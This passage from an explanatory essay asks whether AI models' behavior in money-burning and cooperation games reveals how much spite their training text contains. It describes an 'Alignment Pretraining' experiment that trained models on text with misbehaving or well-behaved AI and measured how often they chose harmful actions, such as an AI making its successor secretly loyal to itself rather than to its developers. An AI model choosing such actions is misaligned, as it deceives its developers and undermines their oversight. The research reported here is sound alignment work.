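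In single-round games, however, the finished models predicted people better, by about four to one. Most money-burning games have a single round, so it is unclear which kind of model would predict them better. A model that never burns money itself could also correctly predict that a stranger will.

Differences between developers also suggest that training after pretraining has a large effect on how models play these games. In Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or generation did. Companies also choose different text, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of later training, but one company's text is unlikely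 to contain 48 times as much cooperation as another's.

### Changing the text itself

The most direct way to learn what text does to a model is to train several models that differ only in their text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this for text about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each:

- The first read ordinary web text and other standard material.
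- The second read the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, including stories about evil machines.
- The third read the ordinary text plus invented documents in which AI systems misbehave, about 1% of the total.
- The fourth read the ordinary text plus a similar number of documents in which AI systems face the same situations and behave well.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the set of scenarios drawn from articles but not the set drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

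| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text clearly affected behavior, but adding good examples had a much larger effect than adding bad ones. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions, so whatever the model learned from them did not carry over to new situations. One reason may be that ordinary text already contained many examples of AI misbehaving.

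All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, but the effect of the text persisted. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

The third model is the most informative case for inferring training text from behavior. Its training text contained more about misbehaving AI than that of any other model, and as a base model it did worst on the article questions. After later training, it chose the harmful action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Someone who saw only these two models after later training would have guessed wrongly which had been trained on more text about misbehavior.

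Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained early on many examples of undesirable behavior may be easier to train out of that behavior later. They cite two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, as evidence that the same is true of toxic text. According to their summary, models trained on some toxic text represent it more clearly internally and end up safer than models trained on data filtered to remove it. Later training needs to discourage toxic language specifically, which is presumably harder if the model has never learned to tell it from other language. If spite works the same way, adding spiteful text could make the finished model less spiteful, at least up to a point.

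Adding about 500 million tokens of invented documents near the end of base training changed the base models' behavior more than spreading ten times as many tokens over all of it. When the researchers added documents about misbehaving AI late, the harm also persisted through later training, unlike in the third model. So even where a model's behavior reflects its training text, it depends on when the model was trained on that text as well as how much of it there was.

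These results come from small models, each trained once and tested on questions with two options. The stories were also about AI, and a model playing an AI assistant may apply those to itself more readily than stories about jealous neighbors. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with stories about spite between people.

### Reasoning back from behavior to text

If a finished model never burns money, that is very weak evidence that its training text lacks spite. Developers have many chances to remove such behavior in later training, and the third model in Tice and colleagues' experiment shows that a model trained on worse text can behave better than another.

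A finished model that does burn money is slightly better evidence, because it must have learned somewhere that people do such things. But nearly every large corpus contains enough news, fiction and history to teach that, so the result is little help in estimating how much spite the text contains. The decision to burn may also depend on a competitive prompt, a question about feelings or a misreading of the payoffs. Before treating it as spite, an experimenter should at least check that the model can state the payoffs correctly and that it makes the same choice when the options are renamed and reordered.

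Repeating the game thousands of times measures the observed rate *b* very precisely but leaves *k*, *m* and *u* as uncertain as before. Researchers can estimate *m* by varying the prompt, and *k* by comparing a base model with its finished version in the same game. To estimate the amount of spite in the text from *u*, they would also need to know how often models burn money after training on corpora with known amounts of spite.

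That would mean training several models as Tice and colleagues did, varying only the amount of spiteful text. Each of their four models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip. Anyone who has the corpus can learn more about its spite, with far fewer resources, by reading a sample.
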